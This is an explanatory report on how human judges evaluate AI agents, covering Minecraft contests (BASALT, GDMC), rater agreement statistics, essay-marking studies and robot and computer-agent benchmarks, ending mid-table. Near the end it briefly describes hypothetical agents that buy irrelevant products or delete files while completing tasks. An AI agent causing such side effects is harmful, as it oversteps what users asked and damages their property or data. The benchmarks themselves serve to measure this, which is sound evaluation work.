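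Human-likeness becomes a less useful sign of doing the task well as agents improve. An agent might build a beautiful house in an order that no person would choose, and a judge who includes human-likeness in the overall verdict would mark it down even though the order made no difference to the finished house. A halo effect could also lead judges to see capable players as more human-like.

Researchers could test how much human-likeness affects overall judgments by comparing only players that did equally well. In the waterfall task, they could select pairs in which both players succeeded and one group of judges rated the final pictures as equally good. A second group would watch the full recordings and say which player seemed more human-like, and a third would say which was better overall. If the third group favoured the players that the second group found more human-like, its verdicts would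 depend on how the players worked as well as on the waterfall. The organisers would then have to decide whether that should count.

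## How do people judge beauty, style and creativity?

The BASALT form had several questions about taste that call for different kinds of comparison. Judges said which player took the better picture of a waterfall, which built the better-looking house and which better matched the village's style.

Judges can assess a house's style by comparing it with the rest of the village, which appears in the recording. A judge who thinks the style is wrong can point out that the house has a sandstone roof while the houses next door have wooden ones. Another judge may think the roof matters less, but both are comparing the house with the same neighbours. Judges have no such reference for beauty, so if one likes symmetrical houses and another finds them dull, they can't resolve the disagreement by looking at the recording.

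Researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value. By this definition, a random heap of blocks isn't creative even if it's new, because it has no value as a house. Nor is a copy of the house next door, which is a good house but isn't new.

The instructions for BASALT's house task require a house in the village's style, so a glass tower among wooden cottages might be beautiful and original but still a bad answer. BASALT had no question about how creative the player was, and a single pair of recordings would be a poor basis for judging that. For example, GoUp's agent built its houses by running fixed scripts, and a judge who saw one house couldn't know how much the next would resemble it.

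### BASALT's prizes for creativity

BASALT awarded prizes for creativity and research based on the teams' methods rather than on what their agents built. Shah and colleagues explain that in 2021 the organising committee chose NotYourRL, which had come third in the main contest, as the team with the most creative approach.

NotYourRL wanted to train a model to predict which of two video clips a person would prefer, then use its predictions to reward the agent. The team ran short of time, so it generated the preferences by rule instead of asking people. Clips of human players always ranked above clips of the agent, which always ranked above clips of random play, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out of the final entry. The preference model may have been what impressed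 the committee, but the judges who watched the recordings never saw its effects.

Milani and colleagues report that the five advisers who voted on a research prize in 2022 tended to prefer elegant, ambitious approaches even when the scores were low. Each adviser chose one team after reading a description of each method and watching a video of the agent, and could also look up its score. UniTeam and KABasalt got two votes each, KAIROS got one and GoUp got none. On the published leaderboard of eleven teams, GoUp was the clear winner, UniTeam came second, KAIROS ninth and KABasalt last. KAIROS and KABasalt both scored slightly below the organisers' baseline.

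The organisers wanted teams to work on learning from human feedback without banning other methods, so they used the extra prizes to reward research they found interesting. The videos may have influenced the advisers, but the advisers' votes aren't evidence that KAIROS's agent made imaginative waterfalls.

### Scoring whole settlements

The Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC) comes closer to judging creative work. Since 2018, entrants have written programs that build a settlement on a previously unseen Minecraft map. Judges walk around the finished settlement because the program usually edits the map directly, which leaves no episode to watch.

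Earlier contests of this kind typically had judges say which of two game levels they preferred. Salge, Canaan and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)*, chose four categories instead, so that entrants would have to balance several requirements. Judges get a list of questions for each category and can also consider things that aren't on it. Here is a shortened version:

| Category | What judges consider |
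|---|---|
| Adaptability | Does the settlement fit the terrain, use local materials and change from map to map? |
| Functionality | Can a player get around, find food and stay safe from monsters? |
| Narrative | Does it suggest a story about its inhabitants and how it developed? |
| Aesthetics | Does it look good and consistent, with suitable variation and nothing jarring? |

The aesthetics questions combine beauty, consistency of style and the absence of mistakes. Salge, Aranha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* that the category is less about beauty than about avoiding simple errors that a person notices at once and an algorithm doesn't. For example, Minecraft's built-in village generator sometimes builds a church with its door several blocks above the ground. A plain, tidy village could therefore outscore a striking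 one with a few such errors.

Judges give each program a score from 0 to 10 in each category, based on all its settlements. A 0 means no discernible effort, and a 5 means the judge can't tell whether a person or a program built the settlement. A 10 means the settlement looks superhuman, or that only a team of experts with plenty of time could have built it by hand. The organisers average the scores over the judges and then over the four categories.

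This scale measures quality partly by human-likeness, so, as with BASALT, it is unclear which humans to compare with. Salge, Aranha and colleagues point out that ordinary players' settlements are often chaotic and jarring, while those of professional builders are carefully designed.

GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* lists these results:

| Team | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Final score |
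|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 5.32 | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 6.10 |
| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.02 | 5.08 | 4.45 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
| PanderWorld | 2.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.23 | 4.76 |
| Niels-NTG | 2.55 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 4.34 |
| Last Minute | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 4.05 | 2.64 |

SpecificProtagonist won every category, so it would have come first under any weights. Its program simulated villagers who gathered materials and put up buildings one at a time, which may explain its high narrative score.

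Second place did depend on the weights. PanderWorld, an underground home for pandas, beat Shadow Wizard Money Gang on functionality and narrative but scored far lower on adaptability. If adaptability had counted for less than about 16% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three categories sharing the rest equally, the two teams would have swapped places.

Niels-NTG came second on aesthetics and last on adaptability. Its program built a library whose books list the papers in a research archive, and such a library presumably looks much the same wherever it is built. But it beat the third-placed team on aesthetics by only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance.

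The competition has kept the four categories. The judges in 2025 were a mix of experts and members of the public, according to the IEEE Conference on Games' *GDMC* page. The organisers could also give an innovation award for technical or academic progress, regardless of the entry's score, similar to BASALT's research prizes. Game Industry Library's *generative design in minecraft in 2026* reports that most entrants still use traditional procedural methods and that generative AI models have done poorly with the judges.

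### Are the four scores really separate?

Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, calculated rank correlations between the four scores for ten programs from the 2018 to 2020 contests:

| | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Functionality | – | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Narrative | – | – | 0.88 |

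Programs that scored well on looks nearly always scored well on narrative too. The same features may serve both. Some programs used torii gates, the gateways of Japanese shrines, to make a settlement feel Japanese, and a judge might reward such a gate on both scores. There may also be a halo effect, since the same judges gave all four scores and a good impression on one could raise the others. With only ten programs, the correlations are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.97 for the highest correlation and from −0.4 to 0.8 for the lowest.

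Aesthetics had the highest correlation with the final score, at 0.93. This doesn't show that judges cared most about looks, because the aesthetics score makes up a quarter of the final score and is correlated with the other three component scores.

Hervé and Salge also tested whether a program could predict the judges' scores. One of their measures was the share of blocks that are mainly decorative, such as glass and coloured wool. Its correlation with the aesthetics score was only 0.32, compared with 0.71 for the share of blocks that provide food. Perhaps teams that planted crops were also more careful about everything else. None of the measures' correlations with aesthetics met the study's threshold for statistical significance.

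### What the judges wrote

In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023) analysed comments from 17 judges of 21 settlements to find out whether the four categories covered everything the judges cared about. One reason to doubt this was a judge in 2021 who scored every settlement by the guide and then found that their favourite didn't have the most points. This is only one person, but it directly shows that a judge's rubric scores can disagree with their overall preference.

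Many comments were about variety. Judges wanted the houses in a settlement to differ, but not so much that they no longer seemed to belong together. Hervé and colleagues could not identify the exact balance. They say the judging criteria leave out variety, although the 2018 list includes a question about whether the buildings vary appropriately.

They also tried to sort the features of buildings into three groups: those that should vary from house to house, those that are simply better or worse, and those that are a matter of style, where the program should make one choice and stick to it. They could do this for individual judges but not consistently across all of them, because judges disagreed about whether some features were a matter of quality or style. Two judges could therefore agree on what a settlement looks like but score it differently. More detailed questions would help only if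 the organisers were willing to decide which features belong in which group.

A single feature could strongly affect judges' impression of a settlement. Judges remembered windmills and towers, and one dug up some mossy ruins to see if anything was hidden underneath. A house hanging off a cliff could spoil the whole settlement for them.

The comments also show how quickly novelty wears off. In 2019, a judge wrote "This entry was very different" about a settlement with skyscrapers. High-rises then became popular with other entrants, and Salge and colleagues report that people who kept seeing the same buildings complained about a lack of creativity. Judges could thus find a tower creative in 2019 and an identical one derivative a year later, because they had seen more towers by then.

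This makes creativity scores hard to compare across years. It also makes novelty easier to judge in GDMC than in BASALT, because every GDMC judge sees several settlements by the same program and can notice when the program repeats itself.

Many participants cared more about the judges' comments than about their scores. Salge and colleagues admit it is somewhat ironic to avoid reducing creative work to a formula and then have judges score it out of ten. Some members of the community have suggested holding a "festival of ideas" instead, with no winners and only written feedback.

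### Rating creativity without a rubric

Psychologists have a well-established way of judging creativity that doesn't need a list of criteria. In 1982, Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which she had tried out on collages and short poems. It works like this:

1. Everyone makes the same kind of thing, such as a collage from the same materials.
2. The researcher recruits judges with experience in the field but gives them no training and no definition of creativity.
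3. Each judge works alone, sees the products in a different random order and rates how creative they are relative to one another.
4. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check whether "creative" means more to them than "well made" or "attractive".
5. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their ratings.

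Reported reliabilities are usually between about 0.7 and 0.9. These figures typically describe the average of the whole panel, not the agreement between two judges. If any two judges' ratings have a correlation of $r$ on average, the reliability of the average of $k$ judges is

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With ten judges and $r = 0.3$, this gives $R = 0.81$. A panel can therefore be quite reliable even if any two of its members often disagree.

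The main objection is that the judges may agree because they share a taste. Experienced Minecraft builders might all admire steep medieval roofs because they learned from the same videos, and might all mark down a good design from an unfamiliar tradition. Amabile answers this partly by definition. She treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The judgment then depends on who counts as suitable. GDMC's judges have included architects, city planners, game designers and AI researchers, and some entrants have complained that certain judges evidently don't play Minecraft. An architect may judge a skyline well but misjudge whether monsters can get in.

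Judges could instead score novelty and value as separate criteria. Separate scores would show whether a settlement scored low because it was ordinary or because it was badly built, and would let judges who had seen different numbers of skyscrapers discover that they disagreed about novelty. However, it is hard to define what makes something valuable before anyone has seen it. GDMC's four categories mostly cover value, and none is specifically for novelty, so a highly original settlement earns extra points only if judges reward its originality under narrative or aesthetics.

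The organisers could easily compare the two methods by having half the judges use the four categories and the other half rate creativity with no guide. If the settlements that ranked higher without the guide were mostly unlike anything from earlier years, the categories would probably be leaving out novelty.

### Votes on buildings by language models

Since 2025, the public has also been able to vote on Minecraft builds by language models. On MC-Bench, a website created by the high-school student Aditya Singh, visitors compare what two models built from the same prompt and learn the models' names only after voting. SourcePulse's *minebench by Ammaar-Alam* describes MineBench, which also ranks models by blind head-to-head votes. Voters see only the finished builds, so they cannot judge how quickly or naturally the model worked.

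Descriptions of the MC-Bench vote differ. According to Creative Collaboration's *A high schooler built a website that lets you challenge AI models* (2025), visitors choose the model that did a better job. According to FavTutor, which gives the example of two tables, they choose the build that looks better or call a tie. If one model built a plain table and the other a magnificent carved block that nobody could sit at, the block might look better, but the model that built the plain table would have done the better job.

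One vote per pair can't separate judgments of looks from judgments of fidelity to the prompt, and nobody seems to have published separate rankings of the models on each. The nearest evidence is from GDMC, where part of the request is that a settlement suit its map (adaptability). Across the ten programs that Hervé and Salge studied, the correlation between aesthetics and adaptability was 0.64, so the two rankings were similar but far from identical.

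A website could measure how judging a build's looks differs from judging its match to the prompt by hiding the prompt from some voters and asking them which build looks better. Other voters would see the prompt and choose the build that matches it more closely.

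## Which way of asking gives more consistent answers?

Two people who watch the same pair of waterfalls may pick different winners. If this happens often, an agent's score depends on who judged it. Researchers have tested directly in schools whether narrower questions reduce disagreement, as one would expect, and the evidence is mixed. In the most detailed comparison, raters agreed less on a typical single criterion than on an overall score, and the sum of 14 criteria was only slightly more reliable than one overall score.

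### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is how often two judges give the same answer. Suppose two judges watch 100 recordings and answer two direct questions about each (the numbers are invented):

| | Created a waterfall? | Harmed the village? |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 10 |
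| Both answer no | 40 | 78 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The judges agree on 80 recordings in both columns. But in the second column each judge answers "no" 88% of the time, so they would agree on most recordings even if they answered at random at that rate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

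$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For the waterfall, chance agreement is $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, which gives a kappa of 0.6. For harm, it is $p_e = 0.12^2 + 0.88^2 \approx 0.79$, so the judges agree barely more often than they would by chance.

Kappa can be low even when the judges are usually right. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, have a kappa of 0.64 if half the players harm the village but only 0.25 if 5% of them do. Publishing the full table as well therefore helps.

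Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of judges and with graded scales, where it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. It also allows missing answers, so it suits data like BASALT's, in which each judge saw only a small share of the recordings.

### Agreement on an episode and stability of the ranking

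Judges can often disagree about individual matches and still produce a stable ranking. Suppose each judge prefers the better of two agents 60% of the time. Two judges who watch the same match will agree only 52% of the time, a kappa of 0.04. But after 200 independent matches, there is a more than 99% chance that the better agent will have won a majority.

To measure stability directly, researchers can split the judges into two random groups, compute separate ratings from each group's answers and correlate them. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain that researchers typically repeat the split 100 or 1,000 times and take the average. Another measure needs no split. If $SD$ is the spread of the ratings and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors, then

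$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}.$$

This estimates how much of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences.

We can try it on BASALT's 2021 results, where Shah and colleagues give a typical uncertainty of 0.7 for each rating. The published scores imply a spread of about 1 or more for the waterfall, 0.7 for the animal pen, 0.5 for the cave and 0.1 for the house. The reliability is then about 0.5 or more for the waterfall, close to zero for the pen and negative for the other two. A negative value means the ratings differ by less than we would expect from their uncertainty alone.

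This is probably too pessimistic. TrueSkill in its usual form assumes that players' skills drift, so some uncertainty remains however many matches are played. Shah and colleagues also thought the top entries clearly beat the baseline at finding caves. Still, the result suggests that thousands of comparisons don't guarantee a reliable order when agents perform similarly.

### More judges, more episodes or more criteria?

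The previous section gave the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of a panel's average rating, $kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$, where $r$ is one judge's reliability and $k$ is the number of judges. The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If one judge's reliability is 0.4, the average of five judges' ratings has a reliability of $2/2.6 = 0.77$. Each additional judge adds less, so the reliability is 0.87 with ten judges and 0.93 with twenty.

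However, this is the reliability of judgments about one particular episode. Agents don't perform equally well every time, and twenty judges watching one lucky waterfall will only establish that this waterfall was good. To see how much this matters, suppose that agents' average quality has a variance of 1, that each agent's episodes vary around its average with a variance of 1, and that a single judge's error has a variance of 3. One judge's reliability on one episode is then $(1+1)/(1+1+3) = 0.4$, as before. With $n$ episodes per agent and $k$ judges per episode, the reliability of the agent's average score is

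$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{3}{nk}}.$$

Here is what a budget of 20 viewings per agent buys:

| Use of the budget | Reliability of the agent's score |
|---|---|
| 1 episode, 20 judges | 0.47 |
| 4 episodes, 5 judges each | 0.71 |
| 20 episodes, 1 judge each | 0.83 |
| 18 episodes, 1 judge each, 5 criteria (half of the error differs by criterion) | 0.87 |
| 18 episodes, 1 judge each, 5 criteria (all of the error is shared) | 0.82 |

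Judging a new episode is more useful than judging an old one again, because it averages out both the agent's luck and the judges' errors. This assumes that recording another episode takes almost no effort, which is usually true of an agent in a game. The organisers should also have each judge watch all the agents equally often, or a harsh judge will lower one agent's score more than another's.

The last two rows assume that the extra questions use about a tenth of the budget and that all five criteria measure the same quality. Averaging the answers then removes errors that differ from question to question, such as misjudging the location but not the picture. It doesn't remove errors that affect every answer, such as those caused by a halo effect. So extra criteria may add a little reliability or none, but they can still be worth including for the detail they provide.

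It's also worth having two judges watch a random share of the episodes. Otherwise the organisers can't measure agreement at all.

### One score or fourteen?

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, describe two early studies of how much teachers' marks vary. In a 1912 study, 142 teachers marked the same English papers, and one paper received marks from 50 to 97 out of 100. In a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked history and geography answers twice, 11 weeks apart. For most assignments, only about a quarter gave the same mark both times.

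Schipolowski and Böhme (2016) ran the closest test of one verdict against many criteria in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*. They collected texts by 1,365 German pupils on seven writing tasks and randomly assigned raters to two groups of seven, with two raters serving in both. One group gave each text an overall score on a five-level scale. The other answered 14 yes-or-no questions about things like punctuation, structure and the richness of the arguments. Each rater had about 80 hours of training for each method. Two raters scored 180 to 210 texts per task, and each rater also scored 30 texts per task twice.

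| Kind of score | Two different raters | Same rater, twice |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| One yes-or-no criterion | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Sum of the 14 criteria | 0.73 | – |

These figures are medians. Those for single criteria are kappas, and the others are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts. Schipolowski and Böhme consider the two measures comparable for these data.

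Raters gave the same answer to a typical criterion 83% of the time, but agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. The researchers dropped the question about vocabulary because agreement was poor on every task. For the persuasive tasks, they also dropped a question about a special quality feature, because nearly all the texts got the same answer.

The sum of 14 answers had a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a single overall score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two raters' overall scores would have reached 0.82. If reliability is the only goal, it is therefore better to have two raters each give an overall score than to have one rater answer 14 questions, at least when the raters are this well trained. But the overall scale came with a written description and sample texts for every level, so the result doesn't show that overall scores given without guidance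 are equally consistent.

A study by Jönsson and Balan seems to support analytic grading instead. They randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading four pupils, each of whom had written four short texts in English as a foreign language. Teachers in the analytic group graded each text as it arrived during the semester, then gave each pupil a final grade. Teachers in the holistic group received all 16 texts at once and gave only final grades. Pairs of teachers gave the same final grade 66% of the time in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% of the time in the holistic group (kappa 0.41).

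In this study, "analytic" meant grading separate pieces of work, not separate qualities. The closest equivalent for agents would be to mark each episode before giving an overall verdict on the agent. The first group also spread its work over months, which may itself have helped. The teachers' rank orders were much more alike than their grades, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, though high correlations aren't hard to achieve with only four pupils. Most of the disagreement was about where to set the boundaries between grades, which matters for a pass mark but not for a ranking.

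In *Analytic or holistic?* (2021), Jönsson, Balan and Hartell repeated the experiment with 74 teachers. Agreement was again higher in the analytic groups. The difference was statistically significant in English but weaker in mathematics.

Rubrics don't guarantee consistency. Jönsson and Balan report that a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby found that most assessments with rubrics fell short of acceptable reliability. They also cite a later review that found rubrics can give reliable results if the criteria are clear and the raters have enough training. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario higher education agency, draws partly on the 2007 review in recommending analytic rubrics for finding an individual student's strengths and holistic ones for cheap, large-scale assessments of whole populations.

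### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In comparative judgment, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of such comparisons from education and other fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Earlier advice, based on 49 sets, was 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9.

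The 17 agents in BASALT's 2022 data averaged far more comparisons than this, at 80 to 108 each, depending on the task. But an agent's performance varies from one recording to the next, while an essay is the same for every reader. If each agent made one recording for each of the 11 test seeds, each recording appeared in only about seven to ten comparisons on average. The data are therefore better suited to ranking agents than to deciding which individual recording was best.

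BASALT also chose its pairs adaptively, using earlier answers to decide which agents to compare next. Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that adaptive pairing inflates reliability calculated from standard errors, and many researchers now pair items at random for this reason. A high reliability calculated this way from BASALT's ratings would therefore need caution, because it might be inflated.

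The benefit of comparative judgment may come mostly from collecting many opinions. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher analysed school essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times. They checked how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results on other assessments. They found that the number of judgments could explain any advantage of comparison.

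In *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned judges to assess 35 texts with a rubric or to compare the same texts in pairs. The two methods took a similar time to reach a stable order, not counting the time needed to write the rubric or set up the comparisons.

English exam boards usually have one marker apply a detailed marking scheme to each essay. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, explain that efforts to make this reliable have been less successful than the boards hoped. They cite research suggesting that several markers making quick holistic judgments can be more reliable than one analytic marker.

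This probably holds for videos of agents too, since it follows from averaging independent errors. The time saving may not, because a marker can skim an essay for an overall impression, but a BASALT judge has to watch two recordings whether the form has one question or eleven. The agreement figures won't apply either, because BASALT's judges had a short quiz and some example videos instead of 80 hours of training.

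### How well do judges of agents agree?

Some studies of agents report agreement, but they tend to measure it differently. For success marks in DeepMind's Playroom, raw agreement with the majority was 88% to 92% on human episodes. For the human-likeness of the simulated shoppers, kappa was 0.53. These figures come from different questions about different recordings, so they don't show that success is easier to judge than human-likeness.

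A fair test would ask the same judges an overall question and several specific ones about the same episodes. BASALT's form did this, but Milani and colleagues report no measure of agreement. We therefore don't know whether a second judge would usually have picked the same winner, or whether judges agreed more about the gate on a pen than about which house looked better. The draw rates of 28% to 44% don't measure agreement either, because when one judge called a draw, another might have seen the same two failures or had a clear favourite.

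The public data might include enough repeated comparisons to answer this question. With 17 agents and 11 seeds, there are $136 \times 11 = 1{,}496$ possible pairs of recordings per task, if each agent made one recording per seed. If the website had chosen evenly among these pairs, the 682 comparisons for the waterfall task would include about 155 cases in which two comparisons covered the same pair, mostly by different judges. That would be enough to estimate raw agreement on each question to within about eight percentage points, and the other tasks would have more such cases. The real number could be higher because the website favoured some matches over others.

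The German essays give only weak evidence that raters agree more on factual criteria than on matters of taste. When raters scored each text as a whole on separate scales, reliability was 0.71 for content, 0.66 for correct language and 0.62 for style. But among the yes-or-no criteria, grammar was one of the least reliable. Raters can agree on what a grammatical error is and still disagree on how many errors a text may contain before it fails.

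The same problem could affect BASALT's question about harm to the village. Attacking a villager clearly counts as harm, but a judge has to decide whether breaking one block of a path does. Checking whether a pen has a gate requires no such decision. Facts can also be hard to notice, which may be why Hosking and colleagues' annotators agreed much less about factual errors in AI text than about refusals.

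### Why judges disagree

Close matches produce disagreement even when every judge is careful. If a share $p$ of judges would prefer the left player, two randomly chosen judges agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, ignoring draws. This is 82% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. BASALT's website chose informative matches, which tend to be close, so its judges would probably agree less often than they would on random pairs.

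Another cause is that people understand the same words differently. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?*, a 2024 interview study of ten thesis examiners, builds on the finding that shared criteria don't produce consistent grades, because examiners interpret the rubric differently and disagree about what makes a good thesis. The phrase "more human-like" is at least as open to interpretation as those criteria.

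Showing judges the same recording twice can help distinguish different standards from carelessness. The German raters matched their own earlier overall scores much better than each other's (0.84 against 0.69), so some of their disagreement must have come from stable differences in standards. More care would not remove these differences, but discussing examples might.

Long videos add another problem, because judges may not all watch the same parts. The time that BASALT judges spent on a house comparison varied widely, with a standard deviation of apparently about 315 seconds, so some probably skipped much more than others. (Milani and colleagues label the figure a standard error, but it is far too large for that with 731 comparisons.)

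Fatigue may also affect consistency. A worker who judged 100 matches at the average speed spent more than eight hours doing so. Schipolowski and Böhme had their raters score some texts at both the beginning and the end, which can show whether standards drift. BASALT could have done the same with a few recordings.

Finally, a beginner may not recognise a block that doesn't suit the village, or may admire a simple trick that an experienced player finds ordinary. BASALT required judges to have some knowledge of Minecraft, but Milani and colleagues collected no further information about the judges' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether experts and beginners answered differently.

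### Consistent answers to the wrong question

The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask about something simple. Milani and colleagues counted right-clicks in recordings of people as a rough measure of how many blocks they placed, and found about 180 per episode in the house task. A program can count clicks with perfect consistency. But an agent that piles 180 blocks in a heap gets the same count as one that builds a good house. Milani and colleagues warn against training agents on such measures.

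A less extreme example is asking only whether the player created a waterfall. Judges would probably agree in most cases, but GoUp would look nearly as good as the human experts, because its poor locations and pictures wouldn't count against it.

A simple calculation shows when a less consistent question is the better choice. Suppose a narrow question has a reliability of 0.95, but even perfectly measured answers to it would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the quality we care about. An overall verdict has a reliability of 0.4, but would have a correlation of 0.9 with that quality if we could average over endless judges. Random error multiplies each correlation by the square root of the reliability:

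$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.49, \qquad 0.9 \times \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.57.$$

Even with one judge, the verdict is slightly better than the narrow question. With five judges, the verdict's reliability rises to 0.77 and its correlation to 0.79, while the narrow question cannot exceed 0.5, however many judges answer it.

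## Do the same differences appear outside games?

Judges can rank Minecraft agents differently on speed than overall, and similar differences appear in tests of robots, computer agents and agents that make videos. In the clearest case, viewers rated one video-making agent last for guiding their attention but second for explaining the subject. In tests outside games, agents also sometimes deliver nothing that people can judge, a problem that BASALT mostly avoided. When that happens, the ranking depends on how the researchers handle the missing work.

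### Progress and preference in robot trials

A robot's policy is the program that controls its movements. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven universities with the same type of robot arm. In each of 612 comparisons, an evaluator arranged objects, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator didn't know which policies they were. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred and explained why in writing.

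Evaluators could base their preference on whatever they liked, so they could prefer one policy even if both had the same progress score. Suppose the robot carries a cup halfway to a shelf under both policies, but knocks over a glass on the way under one of them. Both policies might score 50, although most people would prefer the one that left the glass standing. The progress score also reflects the furthest point the robot reached, so a policy could keep a high score even if the robot put the cup on the shelf and then knocked it off. A preference can take both accidents into account, but it doesn't show whether either policy finished the task.

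BASALT's judges compared players on one of four fixed tasks. Here the evaluators made up their own, and some tasks were so hard or so easy that they revealed little about which policy was better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added the difficulty of the task to the Bradley-Terry model. In a simplified version, policy A wins when it succeeds at something that policy B fails at:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \tau)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\theta_B - \tau)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

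Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the abilities of the two policies and $\tau$ is the difficulty of the task. If the abilities are 1 and 0 and the difficulty is 0, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50%. A then beats B in 37% of trials and B beats A in 13%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail. If the difficulty rises to 4, A beats B in only 5% of trials and B beats A in 2%, since both nearly always fail.

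The full model has several levels of difficulty and allows a policy to be unusually good at some of them. It estimates all of this from the preferences alone. To check the rankings, the researchers ran all seven policies on all the tasks, 4,284 episodes in total. The ranking from the scattered comparisons was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than one from a conventional evaluation on a fixed set of tasks.

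### Partial credit for standing up a bottle

The RoboArena evaluators had no fixed stages for the progress score, so one might give 30 points for grasping a cup and another 50. A rubric can settle this by dividing the task into subgoals. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test where a program checks the subgoals. An AI agent watches a video of a person or robot handling objects, then writes code for a simulated copy of the scene and for a simulated robot that has to repeat the task.

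In one video, a robot picks up a bottle lying on a table, stands it upright and lets go. The record of the simulated attempt contains four events:

1. The robot grasps the bottle.
2. It moves the bottle.
3. It releases the bottle.
4. The bottle stands upright on the table without moving.

If each step is worth a quarter of the score, a robot that grasps and moves the bottle but never lets go gets 50%, and one that never touches it gets 0%. Under pass/fail scoring, both would fail.

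Scoring by subgoals can also introduce new errors. In another task, the robot had to put a lampshade in place, and the first version of the rule checked only where the lampshade ended up. In one simulated scene, the lampshade was already in place at the start, so the robot got full marks without having to move it. The researchers changed the rule to require the lampshade to leave its starting position and arrive again, and the score fell to 25%. They also found the opposite error, where a rule rejected two attempts that had left a bottle standing upright. That rule had the two ends of the bottle reversed and required the bottle to be in a particular spot on the table. People had to review the recordings to find these errors.

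The choice of stages also affects the score. In the bottle task, a robot can earn half the points before it has turned the bottle upright, which is the goal of the task. Another designer could reasonably make the final stage worth half the points.

### A faithful copy and a working one

Tang and colleagues separated task success from a second question, which they put to twelve raters, all of them authors or company employees. The raters watched the original video next to two anonymous reconstructions and answered, "Which result more faithfully reconstructs the scene and interaction in the real video?" Their instructions listed things to consider, such as object layout, motion and physical plausibility, but didn't assign them weights, as in BASALT.

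Reconstructions built with human help and extra information about the scenes had the highest estimated rating for faithfulness. They also had the highest success rate, at 58.8% of tasks, compared with 25.5% for the best AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

An inaccurate copy can still work, though. In one case, the robot stood its bottle upright even though the simulated bottle had a size error of 5.8 cm. Automated measurements also show a gap between accuracy and success across whole agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra copied the shapes of objects more accurately than Fable, with an average error of 0.69 cm against 1.00 cm, but it succeeded at only 10.7% of tasks.

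Raters also found it hard to agree on faithfulness. Three people judged each pair of reconstructions, and all three gave the same kind of answer (left, right or no preference) for 31 of 81 pairs (38%). Random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 11% of the time. When raters saw a pair again later, they repeated their answer in 8 of 12 cases.

### Is a side effect a failure?

In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed recordings of AI agents using websites and answered three separate questions about each recording: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions that made no progress. If a user asks for one product and the agent buys several irrelevant ones, the experts mark a side effect whether or not they also mark a success.

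*CUARewardBench* (2025), a similar collection for agents that operate a computer, instead makes the absence of harmful side effects one of its two main criteria for success. An agent that edits a document correctly but deletes another file would presumably fail by these criteria, though under the first set of questions it can be judged successful and still have a side effect.

This can change which agent looks better. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts by each agent:

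| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the goal | 60 | 50 |
| Achieved it but caused harm | 15 | 2 |
| Achieved it without harm | 45 | 48 |

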